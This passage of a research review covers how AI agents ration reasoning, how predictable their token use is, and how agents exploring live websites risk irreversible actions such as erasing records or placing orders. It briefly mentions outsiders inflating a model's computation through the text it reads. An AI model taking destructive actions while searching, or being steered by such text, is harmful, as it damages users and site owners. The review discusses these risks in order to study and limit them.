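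To check whether the models had at least picked worthwhile questions, Fan and colleagues gave them each question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens to answer it. They then ranked the questions by points per token, scoring a question zero if the model still got it wrong. In one set of ten-question exams, 59 per cent of the questions that models had worked on were among the best by this ranking, the same share that picking at random would achieve. About a third of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model could not solve even with the 40,960-token limit.

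The order of the questions could therefore lower scores substantially. When the easy questions carried the most points, putting the hard ones first lowered the scores of the two DeepSeek-V4 models by 16 to 19 points on average. When told to plan their budget, the five open-weight models that ran locally worked on 54 per cent of the questions in twenty-question exams, up from 40 per cent. But the correlation between effort and points, already weak, fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

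With twenty questions, all seven models scored lower on a shared token budget than under the cruder policy of giving each question its own equal share, by 5.0 points on average. With five questions, the shared budget scored 2.6 points higher. The equal shares had a small advantage because separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with one another. The local models had at most 32 billion parameters, and stronger models might do better, but the two larger DeepSeek models left even more questions untouched.

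An outside program can decide how many samples each question gets instead. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) treats this as a bandit problem, in which each question is an arm and each sampled answer is a pull. Its basic algorithm samples one answer to every open question per round and closes a question once an answer scores above a threshold. Suppose 100 questions have success rates of 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent. Sampling each question until it is solved takes about 520 samples in total, on average. The hardest question needs 100 samples on average, and giving every question that many would take 10,000.

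The method depends on the program recognising a correct answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the method raised by 11.1 points the share of problems for which Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one correct answer, at an average of eight samples per problem. When the program also had to pick the answer, using a model that scores reasoning, the gain was 1.4 points at an average of sixteen samples. A question the model cannot solve also stays open, so it can keep using up samples. The basic algorithm did poorly on problems that sixteen samples had failed to solve. Zuo and Zhu did better by favouring questions whose answers varied, because the model tended to repeat the same malformed output on questions it could not solve.

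Training can also give a model some ability to ration its own reasoning. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model three mathematics problems to answer in a fixed order within 1,024 or 512 tokens. Before each problem, the model either skips it or predicts whether it will need under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512. It first learns to make these choices from the length and success of its own past attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for a problem only if both its answer and its predicted length are correct.

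| Average score out of 3, hard problems first | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| ROI-Reasoning | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Same stages without length predictions | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion parameters) | 0.87 | 0.49 |

With 512 tokens, the untrained model scored 73 per cent lower when the hard problems came first than when the easy ones did. Training reduced this loss to 14 per cent, so the habit Fan and colleagues found is not a fixed limit of language models. The version without length predictions did slightly better at 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training. Ordinary training for correct answers under a limit may be enough when the budget is familiar, while predicting length helps when the budget is tighter. But the problems came from three sources of very different difficulty, and a model could do well by recognising the hardest type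 and skipping it. Three short problems are also much less work than an agent would do in a day.

### Putting a second model in charge

Another approach gives a separate model the decision to continue reasoning. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller with 4 billion parameters to monitor another model's reasoning. At paragraph breaks, the controller lets the model continue, instructs it to be more concise, instructs it to skip unnecessary steps or makes it conclude. In training, a wrong answer scores −1 and a correct one scores 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being shorter than the other correct attempts at the same problem.

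The controller raised the accuracy of a 7B reasoning model by 4.7 points across seven tests in mathematics, science and programming, and cut the text the model generated by 53 per cent. It also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a model it had never worked with, by 2.9 points and cut its text by 50 per cent. These reductions do not count the controller's own tokens, but Wen and colleagues also report shorter total running times.

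A generally capable model did not make a good controller without this training. When GPT-5.6-Luna acted as the controller on MATH-500, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 76.4 per cent, because the controller cut reasoning short on difficult problems. With the trained controller, accuracy rose to 88.0 per cent instead. The trained controller had mostly learned when to leave the reasoning alone. Before training, it asked for a concise continuation at 87 per cent of the breaks on the hardest problems, whereas afterwards it let the model continue at 77 per cent of them.

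The result depends on how heavily training rewards brevity. Doubling the maximum bonus to 1 made the answers shorter still, but on four of five tests accuracy fell below that of the model without a controller. On the 2024 AIME, it fell to 30.7 per cent, compared with 50.0 without a controller and 56.7 with the smaller bonus.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta, September 2026) describes the Meta-Reasoning Agent, which manages a whole project instead of a single trace. Its controller repeats four stages: it assesses the work so far, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends the chosen job to one or more workers with the earlier results they need. The controller isn't told the remaining budget when it proposes steps, so that it also considers steps that would use much of it. The weighing is closer to the VOC than a trained habit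 is, because the controller compares specific computations before running them, but it writes a judgement in words instead of calculating expected gains.

Dahal and colleagues compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with an agent that had the same workers but chose each action in one step from its full history. Across three underlying models and four tests, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 combinations at the largest budget. Average gains were between 3.6 and 4.2 points per test. The table shows results for ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and observed behaviour.

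| ProgramBench score (per cent) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Reasoning Agent, up to 1,200 model calls | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| Simpler control, up to 1,200 calls | 63.7 | 65.3 |
| Codex or Claude Code, up to 1,200 calls | 58.0 | 65.5 |

The systems had equal call allowances, but with GPT-5.5 the simpler agent stopped after using about 18 per cent of its allowance, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its. The Meta-Reasoning Agent's 7.8-point gain therefore took roughly five times as many calls. Unused calls earn no credit on the test, so the results cannot show which agent stopped at the better moment. At least on the tests with written answers, the Meta-Reasoning Agent kept going partly because its designers instructed the controller to continue by default.

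Adding a controller can also hurt performance. With Opus 4.8 and a budget of 400 calls, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6 per cent, against 62.7 for the simpler agent. It also did worse on chess problems, where a sample of the runs suggested that extra checking had led it to abandon correct answers. In other settings, its checking helped. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote proofs, the workers' confidence ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts did so 88 per cent of the time.

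### What a higher effort setting buys

Most operators limit reasoning more simply, by choosing an effort setting such as low, medium or high. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) measured what the higher settings add. The token figures below are estimates calculated from the paper's ratios of accuracy gained to tokens used.

| Model and change in effort | Test | Tokens | Accuracy (points) |
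|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | GPQA Diamond (science) | × 1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | Humanity's Last Exam | × 1.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | AIME 2025 | × 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | × 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | LiveCodeBench (programming) | × 3.3 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | GPQA Diamond | × 2.7 | −1.7 |
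| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to maximum | Humanity's Last Exam | × 1.6 | +2.4 |

The declines are weak evidence that thinking lowers accuracy. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of 1.7 points is only three or four questions. The small gains are more informative because they recur across models and tests. But they don't prove that the extra thinking is wasted, since another point of accuracy may matter a great deal in medicine and hardly at all in a chatbot.

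How much a model gains from reasoning depends on what it lacks. Wani and colleagues found that reasoning as a whole was most worthwhile when each step built on the last, as in mathematics and programming, and least worthwhile when the answer depended on a fact the model might not know. Strong models often have little left to gain. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right sense of a word and found that higher effort raised the small GPT-5 Nano's score from 77.0 to 84.3 per cent but GPT-5.5's only from 95.0 to 95.6. Models that do badly may also gain little. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual puzzles that people find much easier. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting multiplied GPT-5.5's cost per puzzle by nearly a hundred and raised its accuracy from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent. More reasoning did little because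 the model failed to extract the right details from the image.

Long deliberation can also leave an agent without the chance to act. *CLASHarness* (2026) gave ten models computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Going from low to high effort helped five models and made no significant difference to four. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that Kimi-K3's success rate did not always rise with effort on four sets of agent tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that even when the average rises, agents at higher effort fail some tasks they solved at lower effort, though chance variation between runs could account for this.

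### Stopping, allocation and choice of method

Models have learned when to stop reasoning better than they have learned any other part of metareasoning. Training on outcomes has shortened reasoning by a fifth to a half without reducing accuracy, and the skill carried over to new subjects and to new reasoning models. Models learn when further reasoning tends to be useless on familiar kinds of problem. There is little evidence that they can judge this on unfamiliar kinds, or adjust when time becomes more or less valuable.

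Models are much worse at allocating deliberation across tasks. By default, the models tested work through tasks in the order listed, and the successes so far rely on a program that can check answers or on training with three short problems. Until that changes, an operator with many tasks should set a separate limit for each one and not expect a model to save effort for the most important ones.

The evidence on choice of method is mixed. The Meta-Reasoning Agent chooses between a fresh attempt, a repair and a check, and it produces better work at large budgets. But Dahal and colleagues changed its memory, stages and running notes together, so the gain can't be credited to its choice of method alone. Ordinary agents also change how they work when an operator raises the effort setting, according to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, but this is a side effect of the setting, not a decision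 about which method suits the task.

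## Does weighing the value of thinking make an agent more predictable?

An operator who raises an agent's effort setting usually gets more thinking, but cannot tell in advance how much more, what the agent will examine, or what it will do as a result. An agent can be predictable in one of these respects and not in the others. For example, we can easily predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though it is hard to predict which positions it will examine.

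In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured something close to all three. They ran agents five times on the same task and compared the resources used, the actions taken and whether the agent succeeded. They call the similarity between runs "consistency" and use "predictability" for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Low consistency limits how accurately anyone can forecast an agent's behavior. If an agent uses one million tokens on a task today and two million on the same task tomorrow, no forecast based on the task alone can be right both times.

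### What a known price settles

In Hay and colleagues' model, how long the agent deliberates depends on its beliefs, its options and the penalty for each computation. An observer who knows all three can work out the agent's policy before it starts, as well as the effect of changing the penalty. Changing the penalty is therefore a way to control how long the agent deliberates, which would not work on an agent that stops out of habit. In the earlier example with a known option worth 0.5, the agent never runs more than 22 simulations at a penalty of 0.01, and doubling the penalty lowers that cap to 10.

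The limit on the agent's average deliberation has a weak point, which is that it depends on the agent's beliefs. If the agent believed that the same choice mattered a thousand times as much, the limit would be a thousand times higher. Hay and colleagues' agent has its beliefs written down as probabilities, but nobody can read a language model's beliefs in this form.

### An optimal agent with no upper limit

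Even an observer who knows everything about the agent may not be able to predict how long a particular run will last. Hay and colleagues give an example with a known option worth 1/2 and an unknown option that wins either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with both rates equally likely at first. Each simulated win doubles the odds that the rate is 2/3, and each loss halves them, so the agent's beliefs depend only on the difference between wins and losses.

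When each simulation deducts 0.005 from the agent's reward, the best policy is to keep simulating until wins and losses differ by two. The agent is then 80 per cent sure which win rate is the true one. But from a tie, the next two simulations have a 4/9 chance of producing one win and one loss, which restores the tie. (Hay and colleagues print this chance as 1/3, but their win rates give 4/9.) A tied agent has exactly the beliefs it started with, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile again. The agent runs 3.6 simulations on average, but about 1.7 per cent of runs take more than ten, and there is no upper limit.

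The earlier example had a cap because the agent considered every win rate possible, so a long tie was evidence that the unknown option won about half the time and the choice hardly mattered. Here the agent has ruled out a win rate near one half from the start.

A small change in the penalty per simulation can also change the average number of simulations abruptly. If the penalty falls from 0.005 to 0.004, the agent should wait for a difference of three, which raises the average from 3.6 simulations to seven and the standard deviation from 2.4 to 4.9. The agent's chance of choosing the better option also rises, from 80 to 89 per cent. An observer who already knew which option was better could therefore predict the choice more reliably, but the number of simulations less reliably.

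A fixed budget makes the amount certain and the quality of the decision uncertain:

| Rule | Simulations | Confidence when choosing | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a difference of two | 3.6 on average, no maximum | Always 80% | 80% |
| Always run four | 4 | 50%, 80% or 94% | 74% |

With four simulations, 30 per cent of runs end in a tie, and the agent can then do no better than choosing at random. A designer can get most of both benefits by capping the number of simulations the stopping rule allows. With a cap of ten, the agent still chooses the better option 79.5 per cent of the time.

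### How an option the agent rejects can change its choice

Predicting what the agent will examine is harder, as another example from Hay and colleagues shows. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Option C has a known value. Examining A or B reveals its value and subtracts 0.2 from the agent's payoff. If C was worth less than 1 and the agent had to choose without examining A or B, it would take B, which is worth 1 on average.

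Suppose first that C is worth −2, so the agent would never take it. If the agent examines A first, it takes A when it finds 1.5 and takes B unexamined when it finds −1.5. This averages 1.25, or 1.05 after subtracting 0.2 for examining A, which is 0.05 better than choosing at once. If the agent examines B first, half the time it finds 1.75 and stops. Otherwise it finds 0.25, which makes examining A worthwhile, and it ends up with either 1.5 or 0.25. Those two outcomes average 0.875, or 0.675 after subtracting 0.2 for examining A. Starting with B therefore averages 1.0125 after subtracting another 0.2 for examining B. That is only 0.0125 better than choosing at once, so the agent should examine A first.

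Now suppose C is worth 0.9, so it is a useful fallback. After a bad result for A, examining B becomes worthwhile, because the agent can take C if B's result is also bad. This raises the value of that branch from 1 to 1.125. After a bad result for B, the agent examines A with C as the fallback, which raises the value of that branch from 0.675 to 1. The second increase is larger, so the agent should now start with B.

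| Value of C | Net gain from examining A first | Net gain from examining B first |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1125 | 0.175 |

The order switches when C is worth 0.4, well below the value at which the agent would choose C outright.

This can also change what the agent does. Suppose A is actually worth 1.5 and B 1.75. With C at −2, the agent examines A, finds 1.5 and takes it, because checking B would subtract 0.2 and add only 0.125 on average. With C at 0.9, it examines B, finds 1.75 and takes that. The agent rejects C both times, yet C's value determines whether it picks A or B. Someone who had watched it choose between A and B many times could therefore predict its choice wrongly once a better fallback became available.

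It is easier to predict whether the agent will deliberate at all. Hay and colleagues prove that when one option's value is known, computing is worthwhile over a single unbroken range of that value. In this example, the agent examines something whenever C is worth less than 1.35 and otherwise takes C at once.

### How much token use varies between runs

Today's agents do not calculate the value of computation (VOC), but measurements of their token use give a baseline for predictability. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 software repairs four times each. For a given model and task, the highest token count was, on average, about twice the lowest. They also report that token use can differ by up to thirty times between runs on the same task.

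The average ratio of two across tasks is compatible with a ratio of thirty in the most extreme case. With 4,000 combinations of model and task, some large ratios should occur by chance, but chance alone probably does not explain a ratio of thirty. If the logarithm of token use followed a bell curve with the same spread on every task, an average ratio of two would imply a largest ratio of about six. So either token use varies far more on some tasks than on others, or the thirtyfold figure compares different models. Bai and colleagues do not say whether it does, but they did find that token use varied more from run to run on tasks that used more tokens. A factor of two is therefore reasonable when budgeting tokens for a typical task, but it could greatly underestimate the variation on the worst one.

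Part of the variation comes from how providers count tokens. At each step, a coding agent sends the model the whole record of its work so far, so early material is counted repeatedly. If the record starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each step, twenty steps use 580,000 input tokens and forty steps use 1.96 million. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the tokens by 3.4, so a modest difference in the path an agent takes can change the bill substantially.

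Much of the extra spending seems to be wasted. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, models more often went back to view and edit the same files. Models also used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2. A good stopping rule would cut some of these runs short, which might narrow the spread, but Bai and colleagues did not test one.

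Rabanser and colleagues found similar variation in 15 models on web research and customer service tasks. Token and computing use varied widely between runs, especially in the web research. The agents tended to take the same types of action each time but in a different order, and many that could solve a task did not do so reliably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to solve a problem. The runs differed even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off random token sampling wherever the models allowed it. Small rounding differences, which depend on how busy the servers are, can still change what an agent does.

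### Forecasting the cost of a run

An agent that weighed the value of thinking would need to estimate how much thinking a task requires. Bai and colleagues tested this by letting each model inspect the code and estimate its token use without attempting the repair. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, which accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation. All eight models underestimated their use. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, although GPT-5.2's forecast used less than 6 per cent as many tokens as its task.

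Experts' time estimates were not a reliable guide to token use either. Of the repairs they expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the average for repairs they expected to take over an hour.

A separate program can forecast an agent's run better once the run is under way. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained such a program on recorded runs of six models on four sets of tasks. It predicts how many more steps the agent will take and how fast the record will grow, and it revises the forecast after each step. Compared with the best rival method for each model and set of tasks, its mean error was 2.2 per cent higher on average before a run started, and 27.8 per cent lower after the agent had completed some steps.

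Forecasts of GPT-5.4's token use on software repairs were off by an average of 144,000 tokens at the start of a run, and a typical run used between 245,000 and 315,000. During the run, the average error in forecasting the remaining tokens fell to 80,000. Evidently, much of the token use can't be predicted from the task description alone, but the agent's early steps make some of it predictable.

TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the actual figure 90 per cent of the time. In repeated runs of the same tasks, the range given at the start contained it 82 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the agent's own range. TokenCast's range was about twice as wide, at 750,000 tokens, but an operator can plan around it more easily because it contains the actual figure nearly as often as it should.

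Ouyang and colleagues then used the forecasts to decide when to cut off recorded runs. This let the same share of runs finish as a fixed token limit did, with 21.3 per cent fewer tokens. A finished run may still have failed its task, and GPT-5.4 solved only about 40 per cent of these tasks. On new types of task, TokenCast's errors were 31 to 47 per cent larger than those of the agents' own estimates, and it needed 20 examples of the new type to become more accurate than the agents.

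These figures do not account for interference. Outsiders can make a reasoning model compute more through the text it reads, which delays the answer and raises the bill even if the answer stays the same. An agent that weighed the value of thinking could still be vulnerable, because the text might lead it to overestimate what further thinking would achieve. A cap on computation that does not depend on the agent's beliefs would limit the damage.

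### A network that learned to stall

An agent can also learn to control its deliberation without anyone programming it to. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a small network trained by trial and error on a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network earns 10 points for finishing a level and loses 0.1 for every step. It has no separate search program, but its plan improves as it carries information from one step to the next.

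The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step lowers its score, but a two-step detour loses only 0.2 points, and the extra computation makes up for that if it raises the chance of finishing by two percentage points.

Several experiments support the explanation that the network circles to gain time:

- Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, before the plan had settled. The plan was less accurate at the start of a circle than at the same point in other runs, and it then improved about 60 per cent faster per step than it did outside circles.
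- When the researchers made the network wait for six steps before moving, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared. The waiting also raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7 per cent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that forced waiting helps a similar agent.
- When they replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.

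Some circles may still be accidental. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained versions of the network that could stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. These versions replaced much of the circling with waiting, but the total time they spent circling and waiting hardly changed. This only partly fits the theory, which predicts that an agent will deliberate longer when the penalty for doing so is smaller.

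An observer who knew only the rewards would probably not have predicted the circles. The network's later moves were much easier to predict, at least for someone who could see its internal state. Taufeeque and colleagues correctly predicted over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead using a simple statistical model of that state. They excluded the first five steps of each level from the data because the plan was still forming. So the network's actions were hardest to predict while it was still deliberating, which is also when a supervisor would most want to know what it would do.

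*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analyses how the individual components of this network build a plan. But the network has only 1.29 million parameters, and the same analysis might not work on a large language model.

### Does training with a price make length predictable?

Designers often penalize length during training, but knowing the penalty is not enough to predict how long a model will think. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model with the same rule, which gave one point for a correct mathematics answer and subtracted an amount proportional to its length. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, learned to write short answers and mostly kept doing so. The 4-billion-parameter model also wrote shorter answers at first, but its average length then rose because more of its answers were wrong and the wrong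 ones stayed long. The smallest model's answers shrank gradually and then collapsed, and its accuracy fell.

He and colleagues' own method comes closer to testing whether thinking helps. For each training question, the model writes 16 answers, and the program compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. It then rewards length if the longer answers did better, penalizes it if the shorter ones did, and otherwise ignores it. The researchers grouped each model's questions by test and difficulty, and measured how much the lengths of correct answers to the same question varied. In 34 of 43 groups, the lengths varied less than they did with ordinary training for correctness. For one group of competition problems, the average deviation from the mean length fell from 24 to 16 per cent.

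This is the closest available evidence that considering the benefit of thinking makes its length more regular. But the method never weighs that benefit against a penalty for each token, so it does not train a model to estimate the VOC. The measure covers only correct answers in mathematics, and some groups contain few questions.

Regular length can also be a sign that a model is not weighing the value of more thinking. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) contrasts two kinds of reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 and a model distilled from it write more when they struggle, so one attempt at a problem may be short and the next long. QwQ and Qwen3 write at a habitual length however easily they reach the answer. It is easier to plan compute for QwQ and Qwen3, but the length of their output is a weak indicator of whether a problem needed the effort.

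A limited search found no study that compares the predictability of agents trained to weigh the value of thinking with that of other agents. A suitable experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks with different rewards. The first copy would earn points only for correct work, and the second only for correct work within a fixed token limit. The third would earn points for correct work but lose points for each token used, at a rate that varies between tasks and is stated in the instructions. The researchers would adjust the training until all three had similar average accuracy and token use, since otherwise a copy might be more predictable just because it thought less.

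They would then run each copy many times on new tasks. A forecaster who knew the price or budget, and had seen the same number of past runs from each copy, would predict how many tokens it would use, which files or pages it would open and what final action it would take. Repeating each task would show how much of the forecasting error came from random variation between runs and how much from the forecaster's ignorance. Some tasks should be of an unfamiliar kind, because a price that works on practised tasks may fail on others. Other tasks should add a known fallback, as in Hay and colleagues' example, to test whether it changes what the agent examines. If the theory carries over to language models, the copy with a price should respond to changes in that price more predictably than the others, but the files it opens may be no easier to predict.

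## What changes when each trial is a real action?

Simple regret is the right measure for a search only if trying an option does no harm. That holds for simulated Go moves, but an agent that experiments on a live website or a company's database changes things as it goes.

Suppose an agent is testing ten ways to process customers' orders. The best works 70 per cent of the time and the other nine work 50 per cent of the time. The agent tries each one on 100 real orders and then recommends the one with the highest success rate. It will almost certainly pick the best one, so its expected simple regret is below 0.003. But its cumulative regret is 900 × 0.2 = 180, so about 180 more orders fail than if it had used the best method for all 1,000.

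Suppose one of the ten methods also permanently erases the customer's records in 1 per cent of trials. Over 100 trials of that method, the agent should expect one such accident, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Neither regret includes this damage unless the designer includes it in the reward.

A more efficient search can cause more accidents. With 1,000 trials, Sequential Halving tries each method 25 times in the first round and gives each of the two finalists about 283 trials in total. If the dangerous method also performs poorly, it probably drops out early, and the expected number of accidents falls to 0.25. If it scores well enough to become a finalist, perhaps because it skips a slow safety check, the expected number rises to nearly three.

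In principle, an agent can account for this by subtracting a trial's expected damage, as well as a penalty for time, when it calculates the value of computation (VOC). In the earlier example with a known option worth 0.5, the first trial of the unknown option was worth 0.083 before subtracting 0.01 for time. If each trial also carried a 1 per cent risk of damage equal to losing eight wins, the agent would subtract 0.09 in total, which is more than the trial is worth, so it should choose without trying anything. But the agent has to know the risk beforehand. To be 95 per cent sure from experience alone that the risk is below 1 per cent, it would need about 300 trials without an accident.

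### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) draws a related distinction between two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each and then output one, and only that output matters. A control process takes only one path through the world. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot fly several routes and keep the best. Each of its decisions affects the result and determines which choices remain.

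Simple regret fits selection problems, while cumulative regret fits control problems. Demski counts the multi-armed bandit as a control problem because the agent really receives the outcome of every trial. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well, but it picks its moves by selecting among imagined ones. Demski adds that deciding which candidate to evaluate next (the metalevel decision) is itself a control problem, since every evaluation uses up processing time.

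The match is imperfect in two ways. First, cumulative regret assumes that the options stay the same however often the agent tries them, but a controller's earlier choices can remove later ones. Erasing a database, for example, can do this, so even cumulative regret can understate the loss. Second, selection can take place through real events. In natural selection, genes are tested by whether real organisms survive, and Demski regards this as selection even though it resembles a process in which every outcome counts.

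Some readers replied that a different distinction matters more, between a system that searches internally and one that only behaves as if it were optimizing something. Others associate selection with work done in the planner's head, as when someone compares several blueprints and builds only one house. The blueprint example is the closest to the safety problem. Simple regret is a sound objective for comparing blueprints, but not for building ten houses and demolishing nine. Demski offers the distinction between selection and control as a rough clustering of cases and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

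### Searching on a website

Early search agents for the web tested their options by taking real actions on copies of websites. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) had a language model propose up to five actions on a page, such as clicking a link or typing a query. The program carried out each action, stored the resulting page as a branch, and later had a second model rate how close the agent was to completing the task on that page. The program expanded the most promising page next, up to 20 pages per search, and then followed the path to the best page it had found.

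With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 18.9 to 26.4 per cent on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, and from 15.0 to 19.2 per cent on the 812 tasks of WebArena. On a subset of 200 tasks, the success rate rose with the search budget, from 24.5 per cent without search to 32.0 per cent with a budget of five pages and 37.0 per cent with twenty.

The program returned to an earlier page by resetting the whole website and repeating the actions that had led there. The browser's back button was unsuitable because it can lose text the agent has already typed. Resetting worked because the researchers ran the websites and nobody else was using them. On a real shopping site, the agent could not cancel an order by resetting the site.

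Koh and colleagues recognized this and suggested a classifier to stop the search from exploring destructive actions. They also suggested building such limits into the model that rates pages. That model would then have to rate actions before the agent takes them, whereas in their program it sees a page only after the action that produced it. Sampling complete attempts and keeping the best one is riskier still, because the agent has to finish every attempt before anyone can compare them, so seven attempts at a shopping task could place seven orders. This method also worked less well in their test, where its success rate levelled off at about 30 per cent.

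### Simulating the action first

An agent can avoid most real trials by predicting their results. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a system in which a language model writes a short description of what each candidate action would change. A second prompt scores each predicted result as completing the task, on track or wrong. The agent then carries out only the action with the highest average score. The table gives success rates in per cent with GPT-4o.

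| Test | No planning | WebDreamer | Tree search with real actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, 233 tasks on copied sites | 17.6 | 23.6 | 26.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web, 100 tasks on real sites | 26.0 | 37.0 | Not feasible |
| Mind2Web-Live, 104 tasks on real sites | 20.2 | 25.0 | Not feasible |

On the copied sites, WebDreamer's simulation gave most of the benefit of tree search with far fewer real actions. WebDreamer averaged 4.5 actions on the shopping tasks, the same as the agent without planning, while tree search averaged 11.4. It was also over four times as fast as tree search.

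Simulation protects the site from actions the agent rejects, but not from the one it takes. The scores measure progress on the task, so an action that completes the task but also signs the user up for a subscription could still get the top score. Gu and colleagues found that simulating one action ahead worked best, but this misses any harm that appears later. *R-WoM* (2025) simulates several steps ahead, and *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts the next screen in programs such as Word and Excel. Both still depend on the simulator to predict side effects.

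Training a simulator can also move the real trials to an earlier stage. To train a smaller model for WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues ran a program that clicked, typed and selected options semi-randomly on web pages, and recorded over three million interactions. They later removed potentially harmful data, but deleting the record of an action does not undo the action's effect on the website.

### Taking actions back

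*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem et al., 2025) returns to searching with real actions but treats some as irreversible. Scrolling or opening a menu changes only the page in the browser, so the agent explores such actions freely. It postpones actions that may change data on the server. To identify these in advance, it uses a simple rule that flags pressing Enter or clicking a button, unless the button has a label such as "back" or "search".

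After each action, the program checks the requests the browser sent. If they include a type that normally changes data, the program discards every earlier page from the search tree and starts again from the current one. To backtrack, it rebuilds an earlier page in a second browser tab and gives up if the page no longer matches its stored copy.

WebOperator completed 54.6 per cent of the WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, and about 40 per cent of its successes involved backtracking. Adding its components one at a time on 155 tasks gives a less clear picture of what helped:

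| Version of the agent | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Several candidate actions, no tree search | 54.8 |
| With basic tree search | 51.6 |
| With detection of destructive actions and faster backtracking | 51.6 |
| With rules for when to take each type of action | 58.7 |
| With checks in a second tab | 60.0 |

The first and last rows differ by only eight tasks, and the test measures completed tasks, not damage, so it cannot show whether the agent became safer. Of the actions that the advance rule flagged, only about 37 per cent changed stored data. The more reliable check runs after the action, so it can keep the search tree accurate but cannot protect the website's owner from the change. Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that unusual page designs can make their rules fail and lead to irreversible changes.

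In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by how hard their actions are to undo. They put 333 in the lowest class, which covers tools that only read. Of the other 203, they judged only 31 to be exactly reversible and put 115 in the highest class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These draft ratings may understate how hard the actions are to undo, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, 67 moved to a higher class, six moved to a lower one and 75 stayed the same.

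Under this scheme, an agent can exactly reverse an action only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Restoring a backup therefore cannot undo a disclosure, because outsiders have already seen the information.

Restoring even a perfect backup can do harm if other people are working on the same data. In one experiment, restoring a saved file removed the agent's edit but also erased a colleague's later work. In another, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added to it, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. A search that backtracks by resetting a shared system would also erase work that other people had done in the meantime.

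Sometimes an agent can only compensate for an action, for example by sending a correction after a mistaken message. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates such actions from irreversible ones, and its rollback screen marks the effects that the system cannot compensate for automatically. This keeps a supervisor from relying on rollback to undo everything.

### Exploring on a loss budget

If an agent has to experiment in the real world, a designer can limit how much it may lose. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, combine the aim of finding the best option with a cap on losses along the way. They measure losses against a baseline, such as the method a company uses now, whose average result μ<sub>0</sub> is known. A trial with result *r*<sub>t</sub> uses up μ<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>t</sub> of the budget B, and a trial that beats the baseline adds to it. At every point, the running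 total must satisfy

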